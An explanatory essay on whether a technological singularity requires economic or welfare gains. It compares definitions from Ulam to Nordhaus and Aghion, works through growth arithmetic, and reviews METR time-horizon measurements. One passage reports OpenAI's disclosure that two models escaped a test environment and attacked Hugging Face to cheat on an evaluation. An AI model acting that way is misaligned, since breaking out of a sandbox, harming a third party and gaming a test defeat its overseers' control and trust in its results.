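# Whether a technological singularity must bring real economic and welfare gains

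## What is claimed when someone says the singularity has begun

A technological singularity is a hypothesised turning point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier patterns of human affairs no longer hold. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, nearly always as a future event. In 2026, several heads of technology companies began to speak of it in the present tense. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

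Neither remark includes a threshold that anyone could check. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that artificial intelligence (AI) can now improve itself. Altman spoke of a moment he and his colleagues used to discuss over lunch, not very seriously, and he expected it to be "hugely positive".

Altman (2025) had given a fuller account a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*. "The takeoff has started," he wrote, using the usual term for the period in which AI begins to improve itself. Yet he also noted that robots were not walking the streets and people still died of disease, and he wrote about the great gains in quality of life in the future tense. Fortune (2025) noted that he was not yet talking about completely automated self-improvement. In July 2026 he still described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He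 was therefore claiming that a process is under way, not that there has been a sudden break or that people have already received the benefits.

By December, Altman was saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In the same interview he called for limits on "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own intelligence without human input. Such limits make sense only if full RSI has not yet happened. The "eve" remark is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that the singularity had begun, and he probably uses the word loosely.

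Elon Musk also wrote that "we are in the Singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The payments company Stripe told its investors that the singularity began on 1 January 2026, according to a letter obtained by Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, objected that none of the chief executives "has actually defined what they mean". His objection is fair, and it matters because "the singularity has begun" can be a claim about machines, the economy or people's lives.

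### Machines, the economy and people's lives

If the claim is about machines, the evidence lies mostly inside the AI laboratories. It concerns how much of the research AI does without people, and whether each generation of models arrives sooner, or improves by more, than the last. The supporting examples in McDonald's *The scary, scary singularity* include an AI model's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and OpenAI's report that one of its models rewrote code and cut the company's server costs by 20 per cent. But Axios reported in August 2026 that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

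Some people require more than automated research before they say the singularity has begun. Days before Altman's July remark, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, did not count this as the singularity. The models were still pursuing a task people had set, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. By Jackson's standard, a laboratory could automate all of its research without the singularity having begun.

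Stripe's claim is about the economy. In a passage that ftav reprinted in *the silicon god delusion*, Stripe's founders called the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term", but said they had seen a large inflection in long-run trends. Their example was a huge increase in the rate at which people start new firms. Axios added that Stripe's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41 per cent higher than a year before.

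These economic facts are real, but they fall well short of establishing the claim. A new firm may produce very little, or may take its customers from an old one. Stripe's customers are also an unusual sample of the economy, since 88 per cent of the AI companies on a well-known Forbes list build on its platform. Settling the matter would require data on output and productivity for a whole country, or for the world, over several years. McDonald, who takes the prospect of a singularity seriously, wrote in August 2026 that as far as he could tell AI had not yet made the world economy grow faster.

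A claim about people's lives needs different evidence, on health, free time, purchasing power and how gains are distributed. Altman's December prediction is one such claim. He expects AI to end the common cold, and thinks people will look back in 20 or 30 years and "not believe how bad we have it". Marcus makes another when he complains that the promised "age of abundance" has not come.

One of these claims can be true without the others being true. A laboratory might automate its own research years before hospitals, courts and builders change how they work, which is why Axios warned that daily life could take far longer to transform. Economic growth might also speed up for a while because companies are spending heavily on data centres, whether or not the AI systems running in them can improve themselves.

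### Where the word comes from

The term has been ambiguous from the start. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that the trend appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The remark mentions technology and human life but not economic output.

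The statistician I. J. Good narrowed the idea to machines in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

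Good's argument is incomplete because a machine that can design a better machine might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to make it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process can slow down instead of exploding.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in the 1980s and in a widely read essay of 1993. He compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, where the known rules no longer apply and prediction fails. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

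Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the idea to a wide audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He extrapolated trends in computing and forecast human-level AI by 2029. He also predicted, in a line quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2045 people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. Kurzweil has put the accuracy of his own forecasts at 86 per cent, but some independent estimates are much lower. The economist John Quiggin reviewed the book when it came out. He republished that review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) and remarked that the book had previewed nearly all of the current claims.

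Economists have since used the term "economic singularity" for a take-off in economic growth. The next section compares the rival definitions, which requires a few measures and a little arithmetic.

### The economic measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces in a year, and real GDP is that total with price changes removed. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending.

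Take an economy with two goods, care and computing. People spend 90 on care and 10 on computing. Over a year the quantity of care grows by 1 per cent and the quantity of computing by 50 per cent. Real GDP then grows by

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

Suppose that the price of computing fell by 40 per cent during that year, while the price of care did not change. Spending on computing is then 10 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 9, and spending on care is 90.9, so computing's share of spending falls from 10 to about 9 per cent. If the two quantities grow at the same rates again the following year, real GDP grows by about 5.4 per cent. Updating the shares in this way is called chain-weighting. A statistician who kept valuing computing at its original price would report growth of 7.9 per cent, because the old price overstates computing's current share of spending.

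Computing's contribution to growth depends mostly on its share of spending. If that share is 1 per cent, doubling the quantity of computing in a single year adds just one percentage point to growth.

Sanders reported that Altman told his December interviewers that AI is "massively deflationary" and that "GDP may go down" while the quality of life goes up. Falling prices can shrink GDP in money terms, as in the two-good economy, where total spending fell from 100 to 99.9 in a year when real GDP rose by 5.9 per cent. They do not by themselves shrink real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes. If Altman meant real GDP, he needs some further mechanism, such as free services replacing things that people used to buy. A later section discusses how far the statistics miss such gains.

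Two measures of productivity go with real GDP. Labour productivity is output per hour worked: if output grows by 3 per cent and hours by 1 per cent, labour productivity grows by about 2 per cent. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over once growth in both labour and capital (machines, buildings, software) has had its due. In the standard calculation each input counts in proportion to its share of income. Say that capital earns one third of income and labour two thirds, and that capital grows by 3 per cent. Then

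TFP growth = 3% − (1/3 × 3%) − (2/3 × 1%) ≈ 1.3%.

The other 0.7 points of labour productivity growth come from giving each worker more equipment. A boom in data centres can therefore raise labour productivity without raising TFP, so people who want evidence that technology is getting better, and not just more plentiful, tend to look at TFP.

None of these figures measures how well off people are. Consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for a good and what they do pay, comes closer. Someone who would pay 40 dollars a month for an AI assistant and pays 20 has a surplus of 20 dollars. If the assistant becomes free, the surplus rises to 40 dollars and the spending falls to zero. Welfare, the broadest notion, is how well off people are overall, including things they don't buy directly, such as leisure and health.

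### Growth that speeds up, and growth that is merely fast

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Most growth never reaches such a point. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, which means it always takes the same time to double. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date and no point on its curve is special.

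Altman's own description of progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that the singularity has begun. He wrote in 2025 that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is "one smooth curve" (quoted in Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*). That describes an exponential well, but an exponential has no singularity, so people at any point on the curve could say "this is the moment" with equal justification.

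Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Even then the quantity need not reach infinity. That happens only if the rate rises steeply enough, for example in proportion to the level already reached. In symbols, if output Y starts at Y₀ with an initial growth rate g, and its growth rate always stays proportional to Y, then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − gt),

which has no finite value at t = 1/g. With g at 2 per cent a year, that date is 50 years away. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the half-century. This is finite-time growth. Here are the three kinds side by side, each starting at 2 per cent a year with continuous compounding.

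| Path | Output after 40 years | Growth rate at that point | Output after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: the rate stays at 2% | 2.2 times the start | 2% | 2.7 times the start |
| Faster than exponential: the rate rises by 0.1 points each year | 5.0 times | 6% | 9.5 times |
| Finite-time: the rate rises in proportion to output | 5.0 times | 10% | no finite value |

After 40 years the second and third paths have reached the same level, and ten years later one of them is too high to plot. A rising curve alone is therefore not enough to tell which kind of growth produced it. No real economy could produce infinite output, so when a formula that predicts infinite output by a certain date reaches that date, the sensible conclusion is that it has stopped describing the world.

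The world economy once looked like the third path. By McDonald's count, it took about 210 years from 1600 to double, and the next four doublings took roughly 70, 40, 35 and 15 years, the last ending in the mid-1960s. Drawing on the blogger Scott Alexander, he attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. Then birth rates fell, the loop broke, and the next two doublings took about 20 years each. The economic case for an AI singularity is that AI systems that do research would restore the loop, since companies can multiply them by building data centres.

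Growth is accelerated if it has moved to a higher rate and stays there, and accelerating if its rate keeps rising. An economy whose growth rises from 2 per cent a year to a steady 10 per cent, about China's rate in the 2000s, has accelerated growth. Its growth would be accelerating only if the rate then rose to 12, 15 and 20 per cent. The two cases look identical during the climb from 2 to 10 per cent, so a few good years are not enough to distinguish them.

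Forecasts often come as levels ("twice as rich in fifteen years"), which are more useful when converted to annual growth rates. For an N-fold rise over T years, the annual rate is N^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in 15 years takes 4.7 per cent a year. On McDonald's figures, the world economy doubled between about 1950 and the mid-1960s, helped by a fast-growing population. A tenfold rise in 15 years takes 16.6 per cent a year, which would be astonishing by any historical standard but is still little more than half of the 30 per cent a year that economists commonly use as the threshold for explosive growth. At 30 per cent, output would be about fifty times larger after 15 years.

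## Choosing between definitions based on change, growth and welfare

Definitions of the singularity differ mainly in what they require. A change-based definition requires only a dramatic advance in technology or machine intelligence. A growth-based definition requires a sharp, lasting rise in the growth of output or productivity. A welfare-based definition would require people to be much better off by a stated measure. Many writers have proposed definitions of the first two kinds, but hardly anyone has proposed a welfare-based one. Some critics nevertheless argue as if they had one in mind.

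### Definitions that require only change

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) listed nine meanings of the term that were already in use. The table below repeats them and adds a column showing whether each one involves the economy.

| Meaning | What has to happen | Is the economy part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Yes, economic growth is linked to it |
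| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | No |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | No |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future | No |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation appear, such as posthumans succeeding humans | No |
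| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings bigger payoffs and more instability, then a crisis | Only in the run-up |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | Sometimes |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | Only if the domain is output |

None of the nine definitions requires anyone to be better off, and some of them conflict. For example, a clear slowdown in technological progress would count against a singularity defined as accelerating change, but it would be the singularity if the term is defined as an inflexion point. Sandberg complained that writers often conflate elements that probably occur in parallel but need not.

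Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, thought the careful accounts had more in common than this, because they all combine acceleration, discontinuity (a turning point in human history) and superintelligence. But authors disagree about what accelerates. Eden's list includes intelligence, the computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, the growth rate of the economy, its total output, and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Other writers count milestones, such as the first vertebrates and the first primates, which occur closer together toward the present. The type of definition therefore still depends on the quantity chosen. Choosing computations per dollar gives a change-based definition, while choosing the growth rate of the economy gives a growth-based one.

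Some accounts of the singularity probably don't need accelerating progress, either. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Suppose people score 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 5 points a year. Machines would overtake people after 18 years, even though their progress never sped up. The change would still seem sudden, because people notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it.

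Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a similar template, with intelligence as the quantity that grows. Thorstad sets economic versions aside as weaker claims that deserve separate treatment. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which does not involve national income. The hypothesis requires extraordinary growth, because even an intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that the evidence for such growth is poor.

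In his 1993 essay, Vinge went further and denied that wealth alone would amount to a singularity. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote in a passage reprinted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge would therefore not count an economic boom without superhuman minds as a singularity, however much better off it made people.

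### What Kurzweil defines and what he forecasts

Kurzweil's definition of the singularity does not promise abundance, although he is the writer readers most often associate with such promises. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a period when technological change is so rapid and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He calls this period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and says that growth rates will remain finite, though they will look almost vertical to anyone without a technologically enhanced mind.

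Kurzweil calculates his date of 2045 from computing capacity, not incomes. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, and expects 1,000 dollars to buy that much capacity by the mid-2040s. At that price, a world that spends a trillion dollars a year on computation could buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

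The economic gains are separate forecasts. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil predicted that the economy's underlying growth rate would double about every decade. A 2005 essay in TCS Daily applied a similar doubling to productivity. If productivity grew by 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005, it would grow by 7 per cent a year in the next decade and 14 per cent in the one after, making it more than seven times as high by 2025. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), Kurzweil's 2024 book also predicted that food costs would plummet and housing shortages would end.

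The growth Kurzweil forecast did not happen. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) found that between 2002 and 2024 annual growth in the United States exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004 and 2021, and attributed the growth in both years to ordinary economic fluctuations. Kurzweil nevertheless kept roughly to his original timetable for AI. This is consistent because his definition of the singularity never included growth, so slow growth did not require him to change the date.

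Kurzweil's explanation for the missing growth is less convincing. According to FAI, he now says that GDP leaves out most of the value of free and rapidly improving information products. A later section discusses the size of that omission. But Kurzweil already believed in 2001 that the statistics greatly understated productivity, and he still expected *measured* growth to take off. Undercounting alone therefore can't explain the missing growth unless it has become much worse since then.

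### Definitions that require growth

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, gave an early growth-based definition of a singularity as "a period of extremely rapid growth". Consumption per person had been doubling about every 35 years, while computing power had been doubling every two years, or growing about 41 per cent a year. Many enthusiasts thought the economy might soon grow as fast as computing.

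Hanson turned the phrase into a condition. An economic singularity occurs when g, the growth rate of consumption per person, is far greater than p, the rate at which people discount the future, which he put at about 3 per cent a year. The difficulty is that fast growth needs a great deal of investment, and people who expect to be much richer tomorrow have little reason to save today. With Hanson's standard assumption about attitudes to risk, his model comes down to three equations:

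r = p + g (the return that savers demand)

r = iA (the return that they receive)

g + n = sA (the growth that their saving produces)

Here A is the total return on the worst project that anyone funds, i is the share of that return which the investor keeps, s is the fraction of capital that goes into making more capital, and n is population growth. Eliminating r and g gives

A = (p − n) / (i − s).

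Hanson's figures for 1995 were p = 3%, n = 1.4%, s = 0.34 and, somewhat arbitrarily, i = 0.5. They imply that A is 10 per cent and g is 2 per cent, roughly matching the world economy at the time. But as s approaches i, the denominator approaches zero. At s = 0.45, A must be 32 per cent and g is 13 per cent, and at s = 0.48, they rise to 80 per cent and 37 per cent.

People will save that much only if even the worst project they fund pays extremely well. A technology that brought about a singularity would therefore have to raise returns almost everywhere, not just in computing. Hanson doubted that any single technology could do this quickly, but he thought all new technologies together might do it in roughly a century and a half.

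A definition based on consumption per person is closer to welfare than one based on output, since an economy can raise its output by building data centres without raising anyone's consumption. But consumption per person is still an average, so it doesn't show how the gains are distributed, and it leaves out leisure and health.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, defined the singularity in terms of economic output instead. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), he described it as a boundary that information technology and AI might cross, after which economic growth would rise sharply as improvements spread through the economy. For practical purposes he set the threshold at growth of 20 per cent a year, which doubles output every 3.8 years.

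The draft also contains two stronger ideas: growth without an upper bound, and computers so capable that people become "economically superfluous". An economy could grow by 20 per cent a year for a decade and then slow down, with people still doing essential work, and so meet neither of these conditions. Anyone who cites Nordhaus's definition should say which version they mean.

In Nordhaus's model, unbounded growth requires firms to be able to substitute information for labour fairly easily. He simulated an economy in which the technology embodied in capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the labour force stays constant. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Owners of capital eventually receive almost all the income, yet wages grow by 200 per cent a year by year 80, because workers have a tiny share of an enormous total. Growth on this scale could therefore make workers much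 richer while making society far more unequal. Nordhaus also proposed several tests of whether the United States was on such a path, which the later discussion of measuring growth covers.

### Growth rates without limit, and infinite output

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of growth singularity, which it calls Type I and Type II growth explosions. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date.

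Rising growth rates can come from automating the production of all goods. Machines then do every task, so output Y depends only on the stock of capital K and the level of technology A:

Y = AK.

If people save a share s of output, capital wears out at rate δ, and technology improves at rate g, output grows at the rate

g + sA − δ.

The growth rate keeps rising because A does. Suppose technology, A, starts at 0.35 and improves by 2 per cent a year, people save 20 per cent of output, and capital wears out at 5 per cent a year. Growth is then 2 + (20 × 0.35) − 5 = 4 per cent. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 11 per cent. After 70 years growth is 25 per cent. The growth rate never levels off, although neither it nor output becomes infinite at any date.

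Infinite output can come from automating research. New ideas then depend on the stock of machines and on the ideas that already exist. In a simplified version, where capital keeps pace with technology, the rate at which A increases is

dA/dt = A^(1+φ),

where φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. If φ is above zero, the solution is

A(t) = 1 / (A₀^(−φ) − φt)^(1/φ),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(φA₀^φ). Since A₀^φ is the initial growth rate, the date is easy to work out. If technology starts out growing by 2 per cent a year and φ is 1, the wait is 50 years, as on the finite-time path in the previous section. If φ is 0.1, the wait is 500 years. If φ is zero, growth stays exponential, and if φ is negative, growth slows down. The prediction therefore depends on a parameter that nobody can observe directly, and Aghion and colleagues note that the evidence on research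 points towards low values.

Hardly anybody takes the infinity literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "singularity" in its strict mathematical sense, and is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He also gives an example of growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite:

dA/dt = A log(A),

under which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's forecast of a growth rate that doubles every decade has this form. Starting from 3.5 per cent in 2001, growth would pass 30 per cent in the early 2030s, but output would be finite on every date.

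Infinite output is therefore a useful criterion for classifying models, but observers can't use it to tell whether a singularity has begun. For that they need a finite threshold, such as Nordhaus's 20 per cent or the 30 per cent that Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* uses for explosive growth.

Aghion and colleagues also use their scheme to classify earlier writers. They read Kurzweil as predicting growth rates that rise without limit, which matches his remark that growth rates will stay finite. They read Vinge as predicting infinite output in finite time, but that fits him poorly, because his claim was about superhuman minds and he dismissed mere wealth.

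Their own models show why it is risky to draw conclusions about output from a claim about intelligence. In one example, AI improves itself until its intelligence is unbounded, but the direct effect on output may be modest if production still needs physical tasks that people or machines cannot speed up much. Output explodes only if the superintelligence also finds ways to transform physical work.

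A growth singularity can also happen without an intelligence explosion. In another example, automation covers only half of the tasks in producing goods and half of those in research, and φ is one half. Output still becomes infinite in finite time if a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a per cent. This result assumes that machines can replace workers fairly easily across tasks. If they cannot, the remaining human work limits growth. An intelligence explosion is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a growth singularity. *Save 2050* (2026) likewise treats a singularity in AI capability and one in the growth of cities and their economies as separate events. It calls their arrival in the same period plausible but not established.

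"Transformative AI" is a milder standard. The term usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that revolution raised world growth from near zero to a little over 2 per cent a year. The comparison is hard to turn into a number, because a second rise of two percentage points would take growth to about 4 per cent, while a second tenfold increase would take it past Nordhaus's threshold. Trammell and Korinek also include a fall in the growth rate among the possible effects, so the term does not guarantee faster growth.

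### The missing welfare-based definition

No established definition makes human welfare a requirement. Some writers think the concept should involve values, including Ted Chu in Singularity Weblog's *What Is the Singularity?*, though he finds it very difficult to put value into the term as people now use it. He also rejects human happiness as the goal, so he does not advocate a welfare-based definition. More often, writers treat benefit as a further question. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* separates the questions of whether human-level AI is possible and how soon it might come from the question of whether the results would be good or devastating for people.

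There is a good reason not to include welfare gains in the definition of a singularity. Eden observes that people use the word for two very different prospects. In one, superintelligent machines gravely threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with technology and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. A definition that required people to benefit would exclude the dangerous case, which worries many of the people who use the word.

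Economists also distinguish welfare from output. *AI and the Economy* (2026) says that productivity gains do not automatically improve everyone's welfare, since much depends on how people share them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a similar warning from the economist Daron Acemoglu that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains.

A welfare-based definition is still possible, but it would have to specify a measure, a population and a threshold. To take an invented example, it might require the typical person's consumption, adjusted for health and leisure, to rise fivefold within 20 years, an average of 8.4 per cent a year. Choosing the measure would take most of the effort.

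### Definition, evidence or consequence

Many people who demand proof of economic gains use gains for one of three purposes other than defining a singularity, and a lack of gains means something different for each.

If a definition of the singularity requires economic or welfare gains, then a period without those gains is not a singularity. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year has not reached Nordhaus's singularity, whatever AI laboratories have achieved, because his definition requires faster growth.

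If gains are evidence of a singularity, their absence makes one less likely but does not rule it out. How much less likely depends on how soon the gains should have appeared. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a change-based singularity has begun. They also think there is a 60 per cent chance of a visible rise in growth within five years if it has begun, and a 10 per cent chance if it has not. Five years without a rise should lower their confidence to about 31 per cent. If the chances of a rise within the first year are 15 and 10 per cent, a first year without one should lower their confidence only to about 49 per cent. The absence of a rise is therefore very weak evidence at first and becomes stronger over time.

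If gains are an expected consequence of a singularity rather than part of its definition, as they are for Kurzweil, their absence refutes a forecast but not the definition. But anyone who confidently predicts that a singularity will bring rapid growth must also accept slow growth as evidence against one, unless they can show that the gains are late or that the statistics have missed them. Either claim needs its own support.

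Gary Marcus's complaint that the "age of abundance" has not come is a good argument against the executives who promised it, but it does not show that machines have failed to improve themselves. A later section takes up the separate dispute over whether change without gains *should* count as a singularity. The table shows which questions each definition would leave open even if everyone agreed that its condition had been met.

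| Definition | Quantity required | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | A pace of technological change that irreversibly transforms human life | Whether incomes rise, and whether the change is good |
| Superhuman intelligence (Vinge) | Minds that surpass human ones | Whether output grows, and whether people benefit or survive |
| Economic singularity (Hanson) | Growth in consumption per person far above 3% a year | Who does the consuming, and what happens to health and leisure |
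| Economic singularity (Nordhaus) | Economic growth above 20% a year | How long the growth lasts, and who receives the income |
| Growth rates that rise without limit (Aghion and colleagues) | A growth rate that eventually passes every finite level | How many decades pass before anyone notices |
| Infinite output in finite time (Aghion and colleagues) | Output that becomes infinite by a definite date in a model | What the real economy does when the model stops fitting |
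| Transformative AI | Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | Whether growth rises, and by how much |
| Welfare-based (no established holder) | A large rise in a stated measure of how well off people are | Whether AI, or technology of any kind, caused it |

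## Measuring the pace of technological change

Someone who uses a change-based definition of a singularity has to show that technology is changing unusually fast and, under most versions, that the pace is still rising. Nobody has found a unit for technological change itself, so people use proxies such as the price of computing, the dates of great inventions or the tasks that AI systems can do.

### Computation per dollar

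The best-known curve is Kurzweil's, from 2001. It plots how many instructions per second 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century each delivered for 1,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, but his points curved upwards because the growth rate was itself rising. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend had continued through five kinds of hardware, starting with mechanical calculators, so he expected it to continue after engineers could no longer shrink transistors.

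The *Singularity is Near Appendix* gives equations for this pattern. Kurzweil assumes that computing speed is proportional to the world's stock of knowledge, W, and that the resources people put into computing grow exponentially. Together these give

dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W,

so the growth rate of knowledge, c·e^(kt), itself grows exponentially. But the acceleration comes entirely from the assumption about resources. If spending on computing levelled off, the same equation would give ordinary exponential growth.

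As a test of technological change, the curve also has a more basic weakness, which is that computation is an input. A thousand times more computing for the same money may allow a thousand times more useful work, or only slightly more. To describe technology as a whole, Kurzweil had to use a looser quantity, the time between "paradigm shifts", which he believed was halving every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. His figure is easy to reproduce by letting each decade run at twice the rate of the one before:

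10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The arithmetic is fine, but the halving time is an impression of history, and nobody knows how to measure a "year of progress".

### Counting milestones

One way to measure the pace of technological change is to list the great breakthroughs and compare the gaps between them. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists 14, from the domestication of fire to AI. The first gap is 400,000 years, and the last, between the Internet and AI, is 28 years.

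Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all 14 are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. This makes the results very sensitive to the dates chosen. Modis dates AI to 2023. If he had chosen 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years and the complexity added by the Internet would be 65 per cent higher.

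A common objection to such lists is that they over-count recent events, because people know far more about the last century than about the last ice age. The bias could be large. Suppose breakthroughs had always arrived at a steady pace, but the chance that a compiler lists one is inversely proportional to its age. A breakthrough from 1,000 years ago would be a tenth as likely to make the list as one from 100 years ago. The gaps between listed breakthroughs would then shrink towards the present, and the list would seem to converge on a singularity at about the date it was compiled, which for a list made in 1900 would be around 1900.

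Forgetting probably can't explain the whole pattern, since few people would argue that the Stone Age had as many breakthroughs per century as the modern era. Modis also checked his choices against those of Nobel laureates and other scientists, although they too were looking back from the present. He groups many recent inventions together, so that electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane count as one milestone. This helps prevent over-counting, but it also shows how freely a compiler can decide what counts as a milestone.

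The milestones support opposite forecasts, too. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, Modis's data can be read either as the first half of a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, or as a run-up to a singularity. Modis prefers the first reading, and his 2026 paper puts the peak of added complexity at about the present. But he fitted his curve to the first 13 milestones, and its peak falls between the thirteenth and the fourteenth. Since all the points he fitted come before the peak, the close fit is hardly any evidence of a decline.

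Neither the exponential trend nor Modis's own curve has forecast milestones well so far. In an earlier paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. His own curve put the next milestone around 2033, but by his later count it arrived in 2023.

### What AI systems can do

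Tests of AI systems produce new data every few months and don't depend on anyone's memory of history. The most widely cited series is from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task takes people if a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating its success rate to the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

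In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, which began in 2019, and every 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. These rates are equivalent to 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold increases per year. On this measure, AI progress was exponential and its growth rate had increased.

Newer models then became too capable for the task set to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. Understanding AI noted in April 2026 that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also became more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.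 In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

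This unevenness arises because AI companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. In 2026, an AI model produced the counterexample that McDonald cites, disproving the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. This result is strong evidence that change can be fast in mathematics, but weaker evidence about work that nobody can check automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

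People also disagree about the shape of the trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and attributes the recent gains to a one-off improvement from adding reasoning abilities to models whose basic abilities had levelled off. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the data can lead to very different predicted ceilings when only the rising half of the curve is available. The second objection applies equally to Modis's peak.

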